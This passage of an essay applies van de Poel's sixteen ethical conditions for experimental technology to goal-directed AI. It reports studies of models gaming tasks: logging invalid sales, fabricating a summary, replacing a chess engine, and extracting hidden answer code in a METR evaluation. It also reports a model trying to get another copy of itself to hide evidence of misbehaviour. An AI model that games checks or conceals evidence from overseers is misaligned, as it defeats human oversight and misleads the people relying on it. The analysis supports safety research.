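# Ethical conditions for experiments with goal-directed and unpredictable AI systems

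## The sixteen conditions for experiments with new technology

The ethics of experimental technology is a branch of the philosophy of technology. Its central question is when a company, a government or anyone else may use a technology whose effects on people are not yet well known. Medical research has faced a version of this question since the Second World War and now has written codes, review committees and consent forms, but engineering has nothing as settled. The best-known attempt to supply something comparable is a list of sixteen conditions in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015), which the Delft philosopher Ibo van de Poel derived from the ethics of experiments on human subjects. He wrote the list for new technology in general, and his opening examples range from algae made with synthetic biology to automated vehicles. AI is a hard case because AI systems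 can choose their own means to a goal.

The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2016) contrasts how societies treat medicine and other technology. When Steve Jobs launched the iPhone, the consequences of near-universal smartphone use were uncertain, but nobody made him wait until they were known. If he had launched a revolutionary cancer drug, the public would have insisted on a decade of animal and human trials first. Van de Poel quotes an expert group that advised the European Commission in 2007, which warned of serious ethical problems if citizens routinely become subjects "in experiments which are not called by name".

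### Experimental technology and the control dilemma

Van de Poel calls a technology experimental when people have too little operational experience with it to judge its risks and benefits. Putting such a technology into use is a social experiment, even if nobody calls it one. Simulations and laboratory tests help beforehand, but they leave large uncertainties that often shrink only once the technology is in use. Everyone exposed to its effects is an experimental subject, including bystanders.

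On this definition, building another bridge of a known design is not an experiment, but Google Glass, a small computer worn like a pair of spectacles, surely was. *Experimental Technology & The Principles of Engineering Ethics*, a university textbook chapter, treats this as a matter of degree, so even a new bridge can be somewhat experimental. Nuclear power is ordinary in some respects, because engineers have run reactors for more than fifty years. But its waste has to be stored safely for up to 10,000 years, and fifty years of experience is very little compared with that. So whether a technology is experimental seems to depend on which of its effects is being considered.

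Scientists have some freedom to be wrong without moral blame. In *Society as Laboratory* (1994), Krohn and Weyer trace this freedom to royal privileges of the seventeenth century and add that it presupposes a laboratory that contains the effects of the experiment. A trial on a public road or in a consumer market is not contained in this way, so those who run it cannot claim the same freedom.

David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) calls the difficulty of steering a technology in this condition the control dilemma. Early on, designers and lawmakers can still change the technology and how society adopts it, but they do not know what its social effects will be. Later the effects may be clear, but by then so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. For example, by the time the harm from asbestos was beyond doubt, builders had put it into many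 walls and roofs.

### Anticipation and small steps

Most attempts to escape the dilemma try to improve foresight in its early phase. From 1972 to 1995, the United States practised formal technology assessment before new technologies were introduced. In later programmes, under names such as value sensitive design and responsible innovation, designers are asked to think through social consequences while the design can still change. Van de Poel thinks these efforts are laudable but insufficient, because surprises will still occur and people trying to anticipate them tend to focus on thrilling but improbable scenarios. His example is "grey goo", Eric Drexler's 1986 scenario in which tiny self-copying robots consume all the matter on the planet. Drexler later conceded that it was unlikely and that other concerns about nanotechnology deserved more attention. Van de Poel's criticism draws on Sheila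 Jasanoff, a scholar of science and policy, who coined "technologies of hubris" for predictive methods, such as risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis, that are presented as offering control where there is little knowledge to support it. She wanted to add "technologies of humility", methods for dealing openly with vulnerability, distribution and learning.

The alternative is to introduce a technology gradually and correct it as its effects appear. Karl Popper argued for "piecemeal social engineering" instead of revolutionary change, so that people could experiment in a limited part of society and learn from their errors. The political scientist Charles Lindblom held that people have too little information, and too little capacity to process it, for comprehensive planning, so they have to "muddle through" in small steps. Collingridge traced a number of costly technical failures to a lack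 of such trial and error. Aaron Wildavsky, who wrote on technical risk, warned that effort spent on anticipating and preventing particular dangers often reduces resilience, by which he meant the ability to cope with dangers that nobody expected.

Introducing a technology in small steps reveals a harm only if it appears soon enough, and at a small enough scale, for someone to notice it before the next step. A material that causes disease after thirty years would pass every stage of a five-year introduction. Similarly, giving a few hundred people a new kind of telephone doesn't show what happens to a society in which everyone carries one. Incremental introduction therefore reduces the harm that results from ignorance in many cases but doesn't eliminate it, and van de Poel also supports testing beforehand.

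### Martin and Schinzinger on informed consent

Introducing a technology gradually can still wrong people, so the method needs moral limits. Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger proposed one in their textbook *Ethics in Engineering*, first published in 1983. They described engineering as social experimentation and adopted the central rule of medical research, that the experimenter may proceed if the subjects give informed consent.

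Van de Poel gives several reasons why the rule of individual consent does not carry over from clinical trials to new technology. Nobody can identify everyone a new technology may affect, even when it is introduced in only part of society. Even if somebody could, requiring everyone's consent would give each person a veto, however large the benefit to the others. Such a veto causes little trouble in a clinical trial, because a patient who refuses is usually refusing a risk to her own body. But a nuclear meltdown or an explosion at a chemical plant threatens a whole district, so residents cannot opt out individually.

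For cases in which individuals are hard to identify, Martin and Schinzinger proposed that someone widely disseminate the information a rational person would need, in understandable form, and that a group representing people with similar interests and exposure consent on their behalf. If the group must be unanimous, each member can again veto the experiment. If a majority is enough, the arrangement may be a decent one, but van de Poel doubts that it still counts as informed consent. The information requirement fails because the possible effects of an experimental technology may themselves be unknown, so the information a rational person would need may not exist yet. Clinical researchers, by contrast, usually know which effects are possible, even when the probabilities are uncertain.

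The veto argument applies where risks are collective. Van de Poel counts nanoparticles in sunscreen and emissions from mobile phones as largely individual risks, and for products like these, asking the buyer for consent still makes sense. Missing information is a more general problem, because it affects people who buy sunscreen as much as people who live near a reactor. A person who knows that the effects are unknown can still agree to face them, but this is a weaker form of consent than a surgeon obtains from a patient.

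### From three medical codes to sixteen conditions

Van de Poel returned to the moral principles behind consent instead of treating consent as the overriding rule. He took four from *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, a standard work in medical ethics by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress. Non-maleficence is the duty to do no harm, which for him includes minimising risks and taking precautions. Beneficence is the duty to do good. Respect for autonomy protects the choices of individuals and groups. Justice covers the distribution of burdens and benefits, the protection of vulnerable groups and fair procedure.

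To find out what these principles mean in practice, he read three codes article by article. The Nuremberg Code was written after the Nazi experiments on human beings. The Helsinki Declaration guides medical research worldwide, and he used the 2013 version. The Common Rule is the United States regulation on research with human subjects, and he used only the article in its 2009 version that sets out the criteria for a review board to approve a study. He labelled each article with every principle that it exemplified or that could justify it, adding principles until they covered all the obligations in the article.

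Almost every article fitted. A few contained only background, which he marked as explanation. Two provisions did not fully fit: the Nuremberg Code makes each person who starts or directs an experiment personally responsible for the quality of consent, and the Helsinki Declaration keeps the physician responsible for patients' health even after they have consented. He labelled these "responsibility" and argued that the label specifies who bears a duty without adding a new one. He found no specific obligations of justice in the Nuremberg Code. He attributed this to the code's origin, which put consent and the avoidance of harm first, and to nobody having revised it since.

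The good fit is not very surprising, because the categories are broad and he chose them in advance. It shows that the four principles leave out little of what medical codes demand, but not that medical codes contain everything technology needs. Some of the sixteen conditions draw as much on Popper, Collingridge and Wildavsky as on any code. In *Responsible Management of Social Experiments* (2015), Robaey and Simons identified six values behind responsible social experimentation, compared them with existing policies for uncertain technologies, and found justice lacking in those policies.

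Van de Poel then adapted the medical rules to technology. He kept the rules that made sense there, and for each of the others he asked which concern lay behind it and whether that concern still applied. He dropped some rules, including the duties to publish results, to register the study in a public database and to document consent. The table paraphrases the resulting conditions and lists the medical rules behind each one.

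| Principle | No. | Condition | Background in the medical codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-maleficence | 1 | No other reasonable way remains to learn about risks and benefits | No other means of gaining the knowledge |
| | 2 | Someone monitors data and risks, with care for privacy | Monitoring; protection of privacy |
| | 3 | Those in charge can and will adapt or stop the experiment | Readiness to adapt or end the trial |
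| | 4 | Containment of risks, as far as is reasonable | Minimal risk; no death or disabling injury |
| | 5 | Deliberate scaling up, to avoid large-scale harm and learn more | Minimal risk, by way of Popper |
| | 6 | A flexible set-up without lock-in | Minimal risk, by way of Collingridge |
| | 7 | No undermining of resilience | Minimal risk, by way of Wildavsky |
| Beneficence | 8 | Social benefits are reasonable to expect | Benefits to society |
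| | 9 | Clear responsibilities for every stage, from set-up to stopping | Qualified experimenters; an adequate protocol |
| Respect for autonomy | 10 | Experimental subjects receive information | Informed consent |
| | 11 | Democratically legitimised bodies approve the experiment | Informed consent; ethics committee |
| | 12 | Subjects can influence every stage, from set-up to stopping | Informed consent |
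| | 13 | Subjects can withdraw | Right to withdraw |
| Justice | 14 | Vulnerable subjects stay out, get extra protection or profit particularly | Fair selection; protection of the vulnerable |
| | 15 | A fair distribution of hazards and benefits | Access to trials and results; access to treatment afterwards |
| | 16 | Harm is reversible or, failing that, compensated | Treatment and compensation |

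Informed consent, a single rule in medicine, has become three conditions: subjects receive information (10), a public body approves the experiment (11), and subjects have a say in how it runs (12). Condition 9, on who is responsible for what, has also changed. A clinical trial has trained, identifiable experimenters, but the engineers, companies, regulators and users of a new technology may not think of themselves as running an experiment. Unless someone assigns the tasks of monitoring, evaluating and stopping it, quite possibly nobody will do them.

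### Where the list departs from medicine

Conditions 5, 6 and 7 set out duties based on the case for small steps. Scaling up (condition 5) means expanding an experiment gradually and learning from each step before taking the next. Drug developers do something similar when they move from small trials to large ones, but in technology nothing enforces this practice, and commercial pressure often discourages it. A firm that sells to everyone on the first day exposes all its customers to any serious defect that a smaller release could have revealed.

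Condition 6 concerns lock-in, which is dependence on a technology that makes it hard to stop or replace. This happened with early biofuels in Europe. Doubts about their environmental value grew after member states had acquired an economic interest in them, and attempts to change the policy met fierce resistance. Unlike a patient who leaves a drug trial and goes back to the standard treatment, a country that has rebuilt an industry around a technology may have no alternative to go back to.

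*Reflections on the Reversibility of Nuclear Energy Technologies* (Bergen, 2017), a dissertation supervised by van de Poel, distinguishes the ability to stop developing and deploying a technology from the ability to undo its undesirable outcomes, whether material, institutional or symbolic. Having one does not guarantee the other. For example, a government can close its reactors in a year and still have the waste. Bergen based this distinction on the history of nuclear power in India, France and the United States, and concluded that reversibility depends on the context and comes in degrees. Conditions 3 and 6 protect the ability to stop, and condition 16 deals with the outcomes that remain to be undone.

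Resilience, in condition 7, is the ability of the society around the experiment to cope when something goes wrong that no one anticipated. Containment deals only with risks that someone has thought of. If a hospital moves all its records to a new system and lets its staff forget the paper procedure, it becomes more fragile even if the system never fails. An ordinary risk assessment, which lists the ways the new system might break, could miss this loss.

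Condition 8 requires a reasonable expectation of social benefits. Medical codes also require a favourable ratio of benefits to risks. Van de Poel deliberately left this ratio out, because nobody can compute it without fairly accurate knowledge of the benefits and risks, and a technology is experimental because that knowledge is lacking. The reasoning is sound, but the remaining condition is weak, since nearly every inventor can reasonably expect some benefit to someone. Taken alone, condition 8 would allow a technology with a modest benefit and a small chance of catastrophe, so the conditions on containment, scaling up and reversibility have to exclude it.

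Condition 11 replaces individual consent with collective approval. Van de Poel recognizes that a majority could sacrifice a few people for the common good, and he relies on conditions 12 to 16 to prevent this: those exposed can speak up and leave, the vulnerable are protected, burdens are shared fairly, and the injured receive redress. He does not address the difficulty of finding a suitable body to give approval. In his derivation, the condition takes over the roles of both the subject's consent and the ethics committee's review in medicine. A parliament has democratic legitimacy but seldom the time or expertise to examine a protocol, and a panel of experts that could examine it has no mandate to consent on anyone's behalf. A body that does both jobs well is hard to find, and if a product goes on sale in a hundred countries in the same week, it is hard to say whose approval would count.

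Current practice falls far short of condition 11. In *Towards a research ethics of real-world experimentation with emerging technology*, Mollen (2024) describes how experimenters' duties depend on who employs them. The legal scholar Ryan Calo had already pointed out that a university researcher who experiments on people must follow strict ethical rules, while a company that tries the same technique on thousands of its customers, to profit at their expense, has no such obligation. The strict rules also don't bind some public bodies. Mollen's examples include Dutch police projects in predictive policing, which Amnesty International criticised in 2020. He finds no meaningful difference between the kinds of research that would justify this gap, and he notes that partners in a joint project can use it to get around the stricter rules.

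### Prima facie duties

Van de Poel calls the conditions prima facie obligations, a term he takes from Beauchamp and Childress. Such an obligation holds unless a weightier moral reason overrides it. For example, a new flood-warning system covering a whole valley would fail condition 13 if residents could not opt out. That would count against the system, and those who install it would owe the residents a justification, but the lives it may save could provide one. By contrast, Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues claim that their eight principles for clinical research are each necessary and together sufficient, so a trial is ethical if and only if it meets all eight.

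Van de Poel calls the sixteen conditions an argumentative framework rather than a checklist, because they tell people what they have to discuss. He says a list that claimed to settle every case without further debate would be one more technology of hubris. If applying the conditions keeps leading to morally bad results, that is a reason to change them. He also expects more specific versions for particular technologies as their effects become clearer. Philosophers call this back-and-forth between principles and judgements about cases reflective equilibrium.

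Because the list doesn't rank or weight the conditions, a sponsor in a hurry can treat any inconvenient one as outweighed. The safeguard is to have someone other than the sponsor hear the argument, which makes condition 11 even more important. If a condition were overridden often, that would also suggest a problem with either the condition or the practice, and the right to withdraw looks like a candidate. In *Prototype Ethics*, a study of technology tests in streets, homes and online platforms, Mollen (2025) concludes that researchers cannot uphold informed consent or the right to withdraw in such tests without severely altering the practice. Someone who lives in an experimental smart home, for instance, may be able to leave the experiment only by moving out. The prima facie reading permits either rewriting condition 13 or altering the practice, and choosing between them requires looking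 at particular cases.

### Peterson's objection

Martin Peterson, a philosopher at Texas A&M University, rejected the approach entirely. Van de Poel had described nuclear energy as a social experiment in 2011, and Peterson replied in 2013 with *New Technologies Should not be Treated as Social Experiments*. He objects that the proposal merely replaces the question of whether a technology is ethically acceptable with the question of whether it is an ethically acceptable social experiment. The difficulty in both questions is deciding what counts as acceptable, and calling the technology an experiment does not make that easier.

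Peterson's own textbook treats the idea more mildly. According to Oxford University Press's chapter summary, *Technology Assessments and Social Experiments*, the new question might be easier to answer than the old one, though nobody has formally tested the approach in an institution.

Van de Poel replied in the same journal issue with *Why New Technologies Should be Conceived as Social Experiments* (2013). Bergen cites this reply to support the claim that uncertainty about risks and social consequences makes it hard to determine whether a technology is desirable by weighing its costs and benefits. If that is right, the question of desirability has no good answer when somebody has to decide. The experimental approach then shifts attention from the technology to how people develop and introduce it. Peterson's *What is the Point of Thinking of New Technologies as Social Experiments?* (2017)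 criticised three possible motivations for the idea.

In *Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems*, Kroes argues that introducing a technology into society is not an experiment in the sense of the natural or social sciences, especially when the working of the new system depends on more than its technical parts. This is a problem for anyone who expects scientific results from the introduction, but less of a problem for the sixteen conditions. Van de Poel already concedes that there is usually no distinguishable experimenter and that the learning is trial and error, and people exposed to unknown harm have a claim to protection whatever their situation is called.

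Peterson's objection is harder to judge, and it is partly right. Conditions 8 and 15, on benefits and their distribution, require some forecast of what the technology will do, so part of the old question remains in the new one. But an outsider can check most of the other conditions on the day of the launch, when the long-run balance of good and harm is still unknown. These include whether anyone is monitoring the effects, whether a named person has the power to stop the experiment, whether a public body has approved it, and whether the first step is small. An experiment that was acceptable in its first year may also become unacceptable in its third, a change that a once-for-all verdict on the technology cannot reflect.

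So the new question is meant only for effects that nobody can yet foresee, and for those it is easier to answer. Calling the technology an experiment adds nothing when an effect is already known. For example, if a device will clearly help a government track down its critics, a trial period isn't needed to discover this, and introducing the device carefully in small steps would not make it acceptable.

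## What goal-directed behaviour does to the conditions

The sixteen conditions concern effects that nobody can yet foresee, and AI systems seem to produce more of these than most technologies do. *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences* (Van de Poel, 2023) explains why and adds a few requirements on how AI systems may change once they are in use. Van de Poel's explanation covers systems that learn and develop over time, but he pays less attention to the pursuit of a goal, which can make a system surprising even if it never changes.

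### Three properties and three causes

Van de Poel treats AI as part of a larger arrangement of machines, people and rules. A railway, for example, consists of trains and track, the people who run and use them, and the rules those people follow. An AI system adds artificial agents, which carry out tasks that once needed a human, and technical rules that regulate these agents. Artificial agents can have three properties that previously only the people had. An autonomous agent can change its own behaviour without human interference. An interactive agent picks up signals from its surroundings and can alter those surroundings. An adaptive agent combines the two by using the signals to change how it functions. An ordinary thermostat is interactive, since it reads the temperature and switches the boiler on, but it always follows the same rule. A heating controller that learns when a household gets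 up and rewrites its own schedule has all three properties.

He also distinguishes three causes of unintended consequences. Lack of due care means that someone could have foreseen the effect but didn't try, as when the maker of the heating controller never considers people who work nights. Epistemic ignorance means that nobody could reasonably have foreseen the effect with the knowledge available. For example, the schedule might let damp build up in a kind of wall that no one has studied. Indeterminacy means that the effect is not yet settled, because it depends on later choices by people or by the system. Whether a particular house will be cold next February depends on the habits the family forms and what the controller learns before then.

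The three properties strengthen the last two causes. An AI system's behaviour depends on its design, its use and how it has developed since it was built. A maker can sell 10,000 identical controllers and find after one winter that no two follow the same schedule. The outcome is open, and it is also hard to know which outcomes are possible. Van de Poel concedes that the future of such a system may be unknown rather than open, but in practice this makes little difference, because anyone who could predict what a learning system would become could program that result directly instead of having the system learn it.

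### A predictable aim and an unpredictable route

The search for means is another source of unpredictability. Chai and Railton (2025) point out in *Agency in Humans and AI* that people give a goal-directed system an end and some constraints and let it choose the means. A passenger in a driverless taxi gives an address, and the service would be useless if she also had to specify every turn and every use of the brake.

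Someone playing a strong chess program can confidently predict that she will lose, but she can't predict the program's moves. If she could, she would play as well as it does. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, made entirely new moves. A program can surprise its opponent without changing between games, so its unpredictability doesn't come from adaptivity.

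Surprising moves in chess affect only the game, but elsewhere surprises affect containment (condition 4), because a barrier that holds against a passive device can fail against a system that searches for a way through. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a barrier has 1,000 places where something could get through, and that one has been left open by mistake. A passive device bumps into one place at random each day. A goal-directed system whose task would be easier on the other side tries 200 different places a day. The table gives the chance that each has found the gap.

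| | After 1 day | After 5 days | After 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive device, one random contact a day | 0.1% | 0.5% | 9.5% |
| Search, 200 places a day, no memory of earlier days | 20% | 67% | almost 100% |
| Search, 200 places a day, with a record of earlier days | 20% | 100% | 100% |

The passive device has a 0.999 probability of missing the gap on any given day, so the probability that it has found the gap after *d* days is 1 − 0.999^*d*. For the search without memory, this probability is 1 − 0.8^*d*. If the system records which places it has tried, it covers all 1,000 by the end of the fifth day.

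Repairs also protect less against a system that searches than against a passive device, because they mainly delay the search. If engineers close nine of a barrier's ten gaps, the passive device's daily risk of getting through falls from 1% to 0.1%. The system that keeps a record of its search needs about 500 tries on average to find the remaining gap, compared with about 91 to find the first of ten, so on average it gets through on the third day instead of the first.

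The time a system spends searching is useful if someone is watching, because failed attempts can give a warning that a passive leak may not. Monitoring (condition 2) therefore has to cover what the system tried as well as what it achieved.

The example assumes that the system tries places at random and never stops. A real system may follow clues and find the gap sooner, stop after two attempts, or never look for a gap because the direct way works. How much current systems search has to be measured.

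### Meeting the letter of a task

Researchers have studied this mostly under the names specification gaming and reward hacking. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, count an action as gaming if it scores well but the developers or users did not intend it. In one of their eight settings, a model records sales on the last day of the quarter and can reach its quota only by logging an invalid sale, such as one that belongs to a colleague. In another, one task's description file is empty, and the model has information showing that the grading program checks only the format of the answers. Claude Sonnet 3.7 invented a summary of a nonexistent article. Every leading model they tested gamed its task at least some of the time in most of the settings.

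The chess example has a counterpart in a 2025 experiment by Bondarenko and colleagues. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) summarises the experiment, in which models replaced a chess engine with a dummy program. The models' aim of winning was predictable, but few people would have listed this among the ways to win at chess.

Prasad and colleagues tested seven AI agents, which are goal-directed systems that take many steps with software tools and are usually built around a language model. The agents had to make predictions from data, and each task contained a planted shortcut that raised the public score but failed on data the agents never saw. In one task, many records came from the same source, such as a single user. An agent could look up that user's earlier values instead of learning the general pattern, which worked well until new users appeared. Two language models acting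 as judges classed 57.1% of the runs as gaming. The same agent sometimes took the shortcut and sometimes didn't on tasks with an identical structure, so repeated tests can show how often an agent takes it but not whether it will do so next time.

Nobody planted the shortcuts in a case from June 2026. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, was trying to measure how long a task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. It detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. If METR counted the cheating as failure, the estimate was about 11 hours, and if it counted the cheating as success, more than 270. It regards neither figure as a robust measurement. (OpenAI had the right to approve the post, though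 METR states that the review did not change its conclusions.)

Reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards results and so strengthens whatever behaviour produced them, seems to be part of the explanation. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models before and after this kind of training in reasoning and found that the rate of gaming rose by 32% to 170%. The rise was much larger in coding tasks than in others, and they suggest this may be because much of the training consisted of coding. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports a rate of 0.6% without this training and 13.9% with it.

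Models also tend to cheat more on harder tasks. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) found that coding models usually begin with an honest attempt and start searching for the answer when that attempt stalls, mostly on the hardest problems. If they don't find it in one place, they look more widely. Gui had sealed the environment carefully, and the barrier held. *The Troy Moment* (2026) describes the mechanism as persistence, in which a system keeps optimising after it runs out of legitimate options, and ordinary work becomes a search for a loophole. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, models that almost never gamed the standard tasks did so more often on harder versions.

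Goal-directed behaviour creates a problem for scaling up (condition 5), which van de Poel's earlier framework describes mainly in terms of how many people a technology reaches. A firm that gives an agent a hundred easy jobs and then a hundred thousand has still not learned what the agent does with a hard one. Each step has to be a small increase in task difficulty and access to tools, as well as in the number of users.

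*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) is more sceptical, rating the evidence on reward hacking as only "weakly plausible". It bases this on two studies from 2024 and 2025, including the chess experiment, and cites low base rates and artificial conditions. In the 2024 study by Denison and colleagues, models tampered with their own reward in fewer than one run in a hundred. The rates in the 2026 results above are not low, but most of those results also come from artificial conditions, since the researchers built tasks in which gaming was possible and advantageous. METR's case is less artificial, though it also took place in a test. The evidence therefore supports the claim that current agents search for unintended routes when a task is hard and such routes exist, but it doesn't show how often this happens in an office or a hospital.

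This changes which of the three causes applies. If an agent that plans a hospital's operations meets its waiting-time target in a way nobody thought of, that particular way may have been unforeseeable. But developers can now foresee that an agent with a hard target may look for unexpected ways to meet it. A developer who leaves known gaps in a barrier because no one could guess which of them the agent would use is showing a lack of due care. Epistemic ignorance excuses developers only if they prepared for the general possibility that the agent would find an unexpected way to meet its target.

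### Meta-values and the case against machine morality

Van de Poel considers two existing ways of preventing unintended consequences. One is to design AI systems for human values, such as fairness and respect for autonomy. He supports this, but it mainly increases due care and leaves the other two causes in place. A system may also "disembody" a value its designers gave it, by adapting until it no longer serves that value.

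The other is machine ethics, the attempt to build moral reasoning into AI systems so that they keep their own development within bounds. He rejects it for two reasons. First, people do not fully understand what human moral capacities consist of, and artificial versions are still very far off, so making them a condition of responsible AI would also require a moratorium. Second, even successful machine ethics would not remove epistemic ignorance or indeterminacy. Attempts to control an environment with more complex and more tightly connected machinery have often produced more surprises.

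His own proposal is meaningful human control over how AI systems evolve. The phrase comes from the debate about military drones, where it meant that a person should decide whether to kill, with adequate information and time to reflect. Applied to a system's evolution, it requires a set of meta-values, which limit how a system may change without fixing every purpose it must serve:

- Reversibility means that people can return the system to an earlier version, for instance from copies stored along the way.
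- Adaptability means that they can intervene and correct its course.
- Transparency lets them find out how and why it changed.
- Accountability means that someone has to answer for the change.

He leaves out fairness and doing no harm because what counts as fair or harmful depends more on context and may change. The meta-values extend the sixteen conditions, mostly by restating conditions 2, 3, 6 and 9 for a technology that alters itself.

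Some of the 2023 argument has dated. Van de Poel wrote that people had more reason to worry about AI systems that were not intelligent enough for their tasks than about systems that were too intelligent, and he called an AI takeover unrealistic for the foreseeable future. Incompetent systems still cause harm, but the model that METR struggled to measure was hard to measure partly because it was skilled, and even the lowest estimate put it at tasks of about 11 hours. METR now considers catastrophic loss of control when it evaluates a model. It believes that current models' limited capability is the main thing keeping this risk down, and it expects the models' own tendencies to matter more as capability grows. Van de Poel's statement that machine morality is very far off also needs qualifying. Chai and Railton mention that Anthropic's Constitutional AI project is drawing up a catalogue of principles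 for its models. Developers are going ahead with this kind of work although it is disputable whether training on such principles produces moral judgement or only an imitation of it. Van de Poel's second reason still stands because it doesn't depend on the state of the art.

Chai and Railton defend something close to the view he rejects. They argue that an AI agent under the complete control of a malicious owner would not be safe, and that a driverless car has to react before anyone could advise it. They compare such agents to children, who are often out of their parents' sight and are safe then only if they have learned to regulate themselves. They admit the comparison has limits, since humans inherit dispositions towards cooperation that AI agents lack. They also want outside standards and tests.

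Decisions that take a fraction of a second must rely on the machine's own judgement, because no human can take part in them. But that judgement looks unreliable as a means of containment. Prasad and colleagues examined the runs in which agents had gamed the task. In the large majority of these runs, six of the seven agents showed they were aware of the problem, by naming the shortcut or questioning the method, but took the shortcut anyway. Training may make agents better at avoiding the faults they recognise, but until it does, the limits on what an agent can access have to hold whatever the agent concludes.

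### Whether meta-values can be immutable

Van de Poel wants developers to build the meta-values into AI systems as hard constraints that cannot change as the systems evolve. How realistic this is depends on where in the system developers place them.

Written rules can reduce gaming without preventing it. Prasad and colleagues warned models against the kind of shortcut the tasks contained in half of their runs, and the rate of gaming was 54.0% with the warning and 60.2% without it. The effect varied widely between models. GPT-5.4's rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose somewhat. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues got a larger reduction by naming the specific thing the model should not exploit, but some gaming remained. Training may not be enough either. In the 2024 study by Denison and colleagues, neither retraining nor harmlessness training eliminated the tampering.

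Changing the environment seems to work better than adding instructions. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, simple hardening of the environment cut exploits by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7% in relative terms, without reducing task success. This implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. The studies used different tasks, so their figures are not strictly comparable, but the direction of the difference makes sense because an instruction is only one of the things a model takes into account, while blocking access to a file prevents the model from opening it however it reasons.

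By this standard, reversibility is the easiest meta-value to secure, because a developer can keep old versions where the system cannot alter them. Transparency is harder because, although an outside log can record every action, the reasons for an action often have to come from the model's written reasoning, which may mislead. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly, since this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring could also catch worse tendencies. But it added that a future model with far fewer visible faults could be more worrying, because it might have learned to evade detection. The incidents OpenAI had reported to METR included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. Nobody can program accountability into a model, because accountability means that people and organisations have to answer for what happens.

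It also matters whom the constraint is meant to bind. A developer can lock a system out of its own version store but still has access to it. Locking the developer out as well would sacrifice adaptability, and van de Poel argues elsewhere in the same chapter that systems should stay open to human intervention. He calls this openness human indeterminacy and contrasts it with the technical indeterminacy of a machine that changes by itself. He accepts losing some human indeterminacy to gain safety, as with a chainsaw that runs only when the user presses two controls. But he warns that trying to make AI completely fail-safe could remove the openness that people need in order to correct it. "Immutable" can therefore mean at most that the system cannot remove the constraint. Whether its owner may remove it is a question for law and for the public bodies that condition 11 requires.

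### Adaptivity when the weights stay fixed

Adaptivity seems to fit current language models badly. Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output, and ordinary use does not change them. Timaite and Castelle observe in *Agents without Agency* that present-day models cannot learn continually. If so, a model that millions of people have used for six months is still the same model that its developer released.

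An AI agent's behaviour depends on more than its weights. During a task, the result of each step becomes input to the next, so the agent's behaviour changes as it works. Many agents also keep notes between tasks. Chai and Railton describe an assistant that learns from earlier conversations which films and show times a person prefers, then buys a ticket without asking again. They report progress in test-time training, which lets agents adapt during use. Developers also replace the underlying model from time to time, often without renaming the product.

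So adaptivity belongs to the whole system, which is also where van de Poel locates the ethical questions about AI. In most current products, the largest changes come from the developer's decisions. Accountability is therefore easier than he feared, because someone chose to release the update and can explain why. The smaller changes, in notes and stored preferences, are easier to overlook. A company that restores last month's weights but leaves the agent's memory in place has restored only part of the system. To return to an earlier version, it would need copies of the weights, the memory, the standing instructions and the list of tools the agent may use.

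### Restoring the system and undoing its effects

In a footnote, van de Poel limits the demand for reversibility to the evolution of an AI system. He does not require that all the consequences of using the system be reversible, since this would be unfeasible and unrealistic. In this report, "system reversibility" means the ability to return an AI system to an earlier version, and "effect reversibility" means the ability to undo what the system has caused in the world.

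Suppose an agent that handles a small firm's correspondence sends the wrong price list to 400 customers on Monday. On Tuesday the firm restores last week's version of the agent, but the customers still have the list, and some have placed orders. The meta-value requires only that the system be reversible, which is a reasonable limit because no technology could make all its effects reversible. But condition 16 requires that harm be reversible or compensated, so a firm can satisfy the meta-value without satisfying the condition.

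System reversibility also cannot remove a tendency that every available version shares, though it works well when an update has made a system worse. The studies of gaming suggest that the search for unintended routes is often such a tendency. When it is, the remedy is to stop the system or restrict what it can reach, which falls under conditions 3 and 4.

How reversible a goal-directed system's effects are depends a good deal on which actions its operator permits. The firm could hold the agent's draft messages for an hour before sending them, or require a person to approve payments and deletions. These measures take time and reduce the advantage of using an agent, but they are more useful to a bystander than a stored copy of the software because they apply before the effect occurs.

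### Does agency belong to the model?

All of this assumes that it makes sense to call an AI system goal-directed. Timaite and Castelle deny that agency is a property of a model. Drawing on sociology and linguistic anthropology, they argue that people ascribe agency to one another in particular settings, and that treating someone as an agent means expecting her to answer for what she does. On this view, it is confused to say that models are becoming "more agentic", because there is no quantity inside the model to increase. They ask whether a user would seriously praise or blame an AI agent, or accept its explanation as an answer, and they think most of these questions still sound absurd. They also criticise deception experiments in which researchers instruct a model to want something and then report that it schemed, because in their view the researchers treated the model as an agent before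 the experiment began.

Chai and Railton use "agency" differently, to mean a set of capacities that a system can have to different degrees: representing the environment, having goals, forming expectations, deciding, planning, learning, and doing all this with some independence. A robotic vacuum cleaner has a little of several of these, and a person has much more of each.

Most of the conditions for a responsible experiment do not depend on whether the system is "really" an agent. Containment depends on how many routes a system tries and how many are open, and an engineer can count both in the logs. Gui regards the coding models' behaviour as a learned shortcut rather than a sign of intelligence, but this interpretation does not make the barrier any stronger. The sceptics are also right that the setting matters. METR believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can influence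 how often a model cheats, so a test of the model alone may not predict how it behaves with another company's instructions and tools.

The dispute does matter for conditions 9 and 16, on responsibility and compensation. Timaite and Castelle warn of "agency washing", in which a company encourages the public to see its product as an agent so that blame falls on the product. Chai and Railton suggest that the law could hold AI agents accountable much as it does corporations, which also lack a unified mind. But an AI agent, unlike a corporation, ordinarily has no assets or directors, so if the agent alone were responsible, an injured bystander would have nobody to collect from. Condition 9 therefore has to name people or organisations, however capable the system is.

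## Search-and-rescue robots

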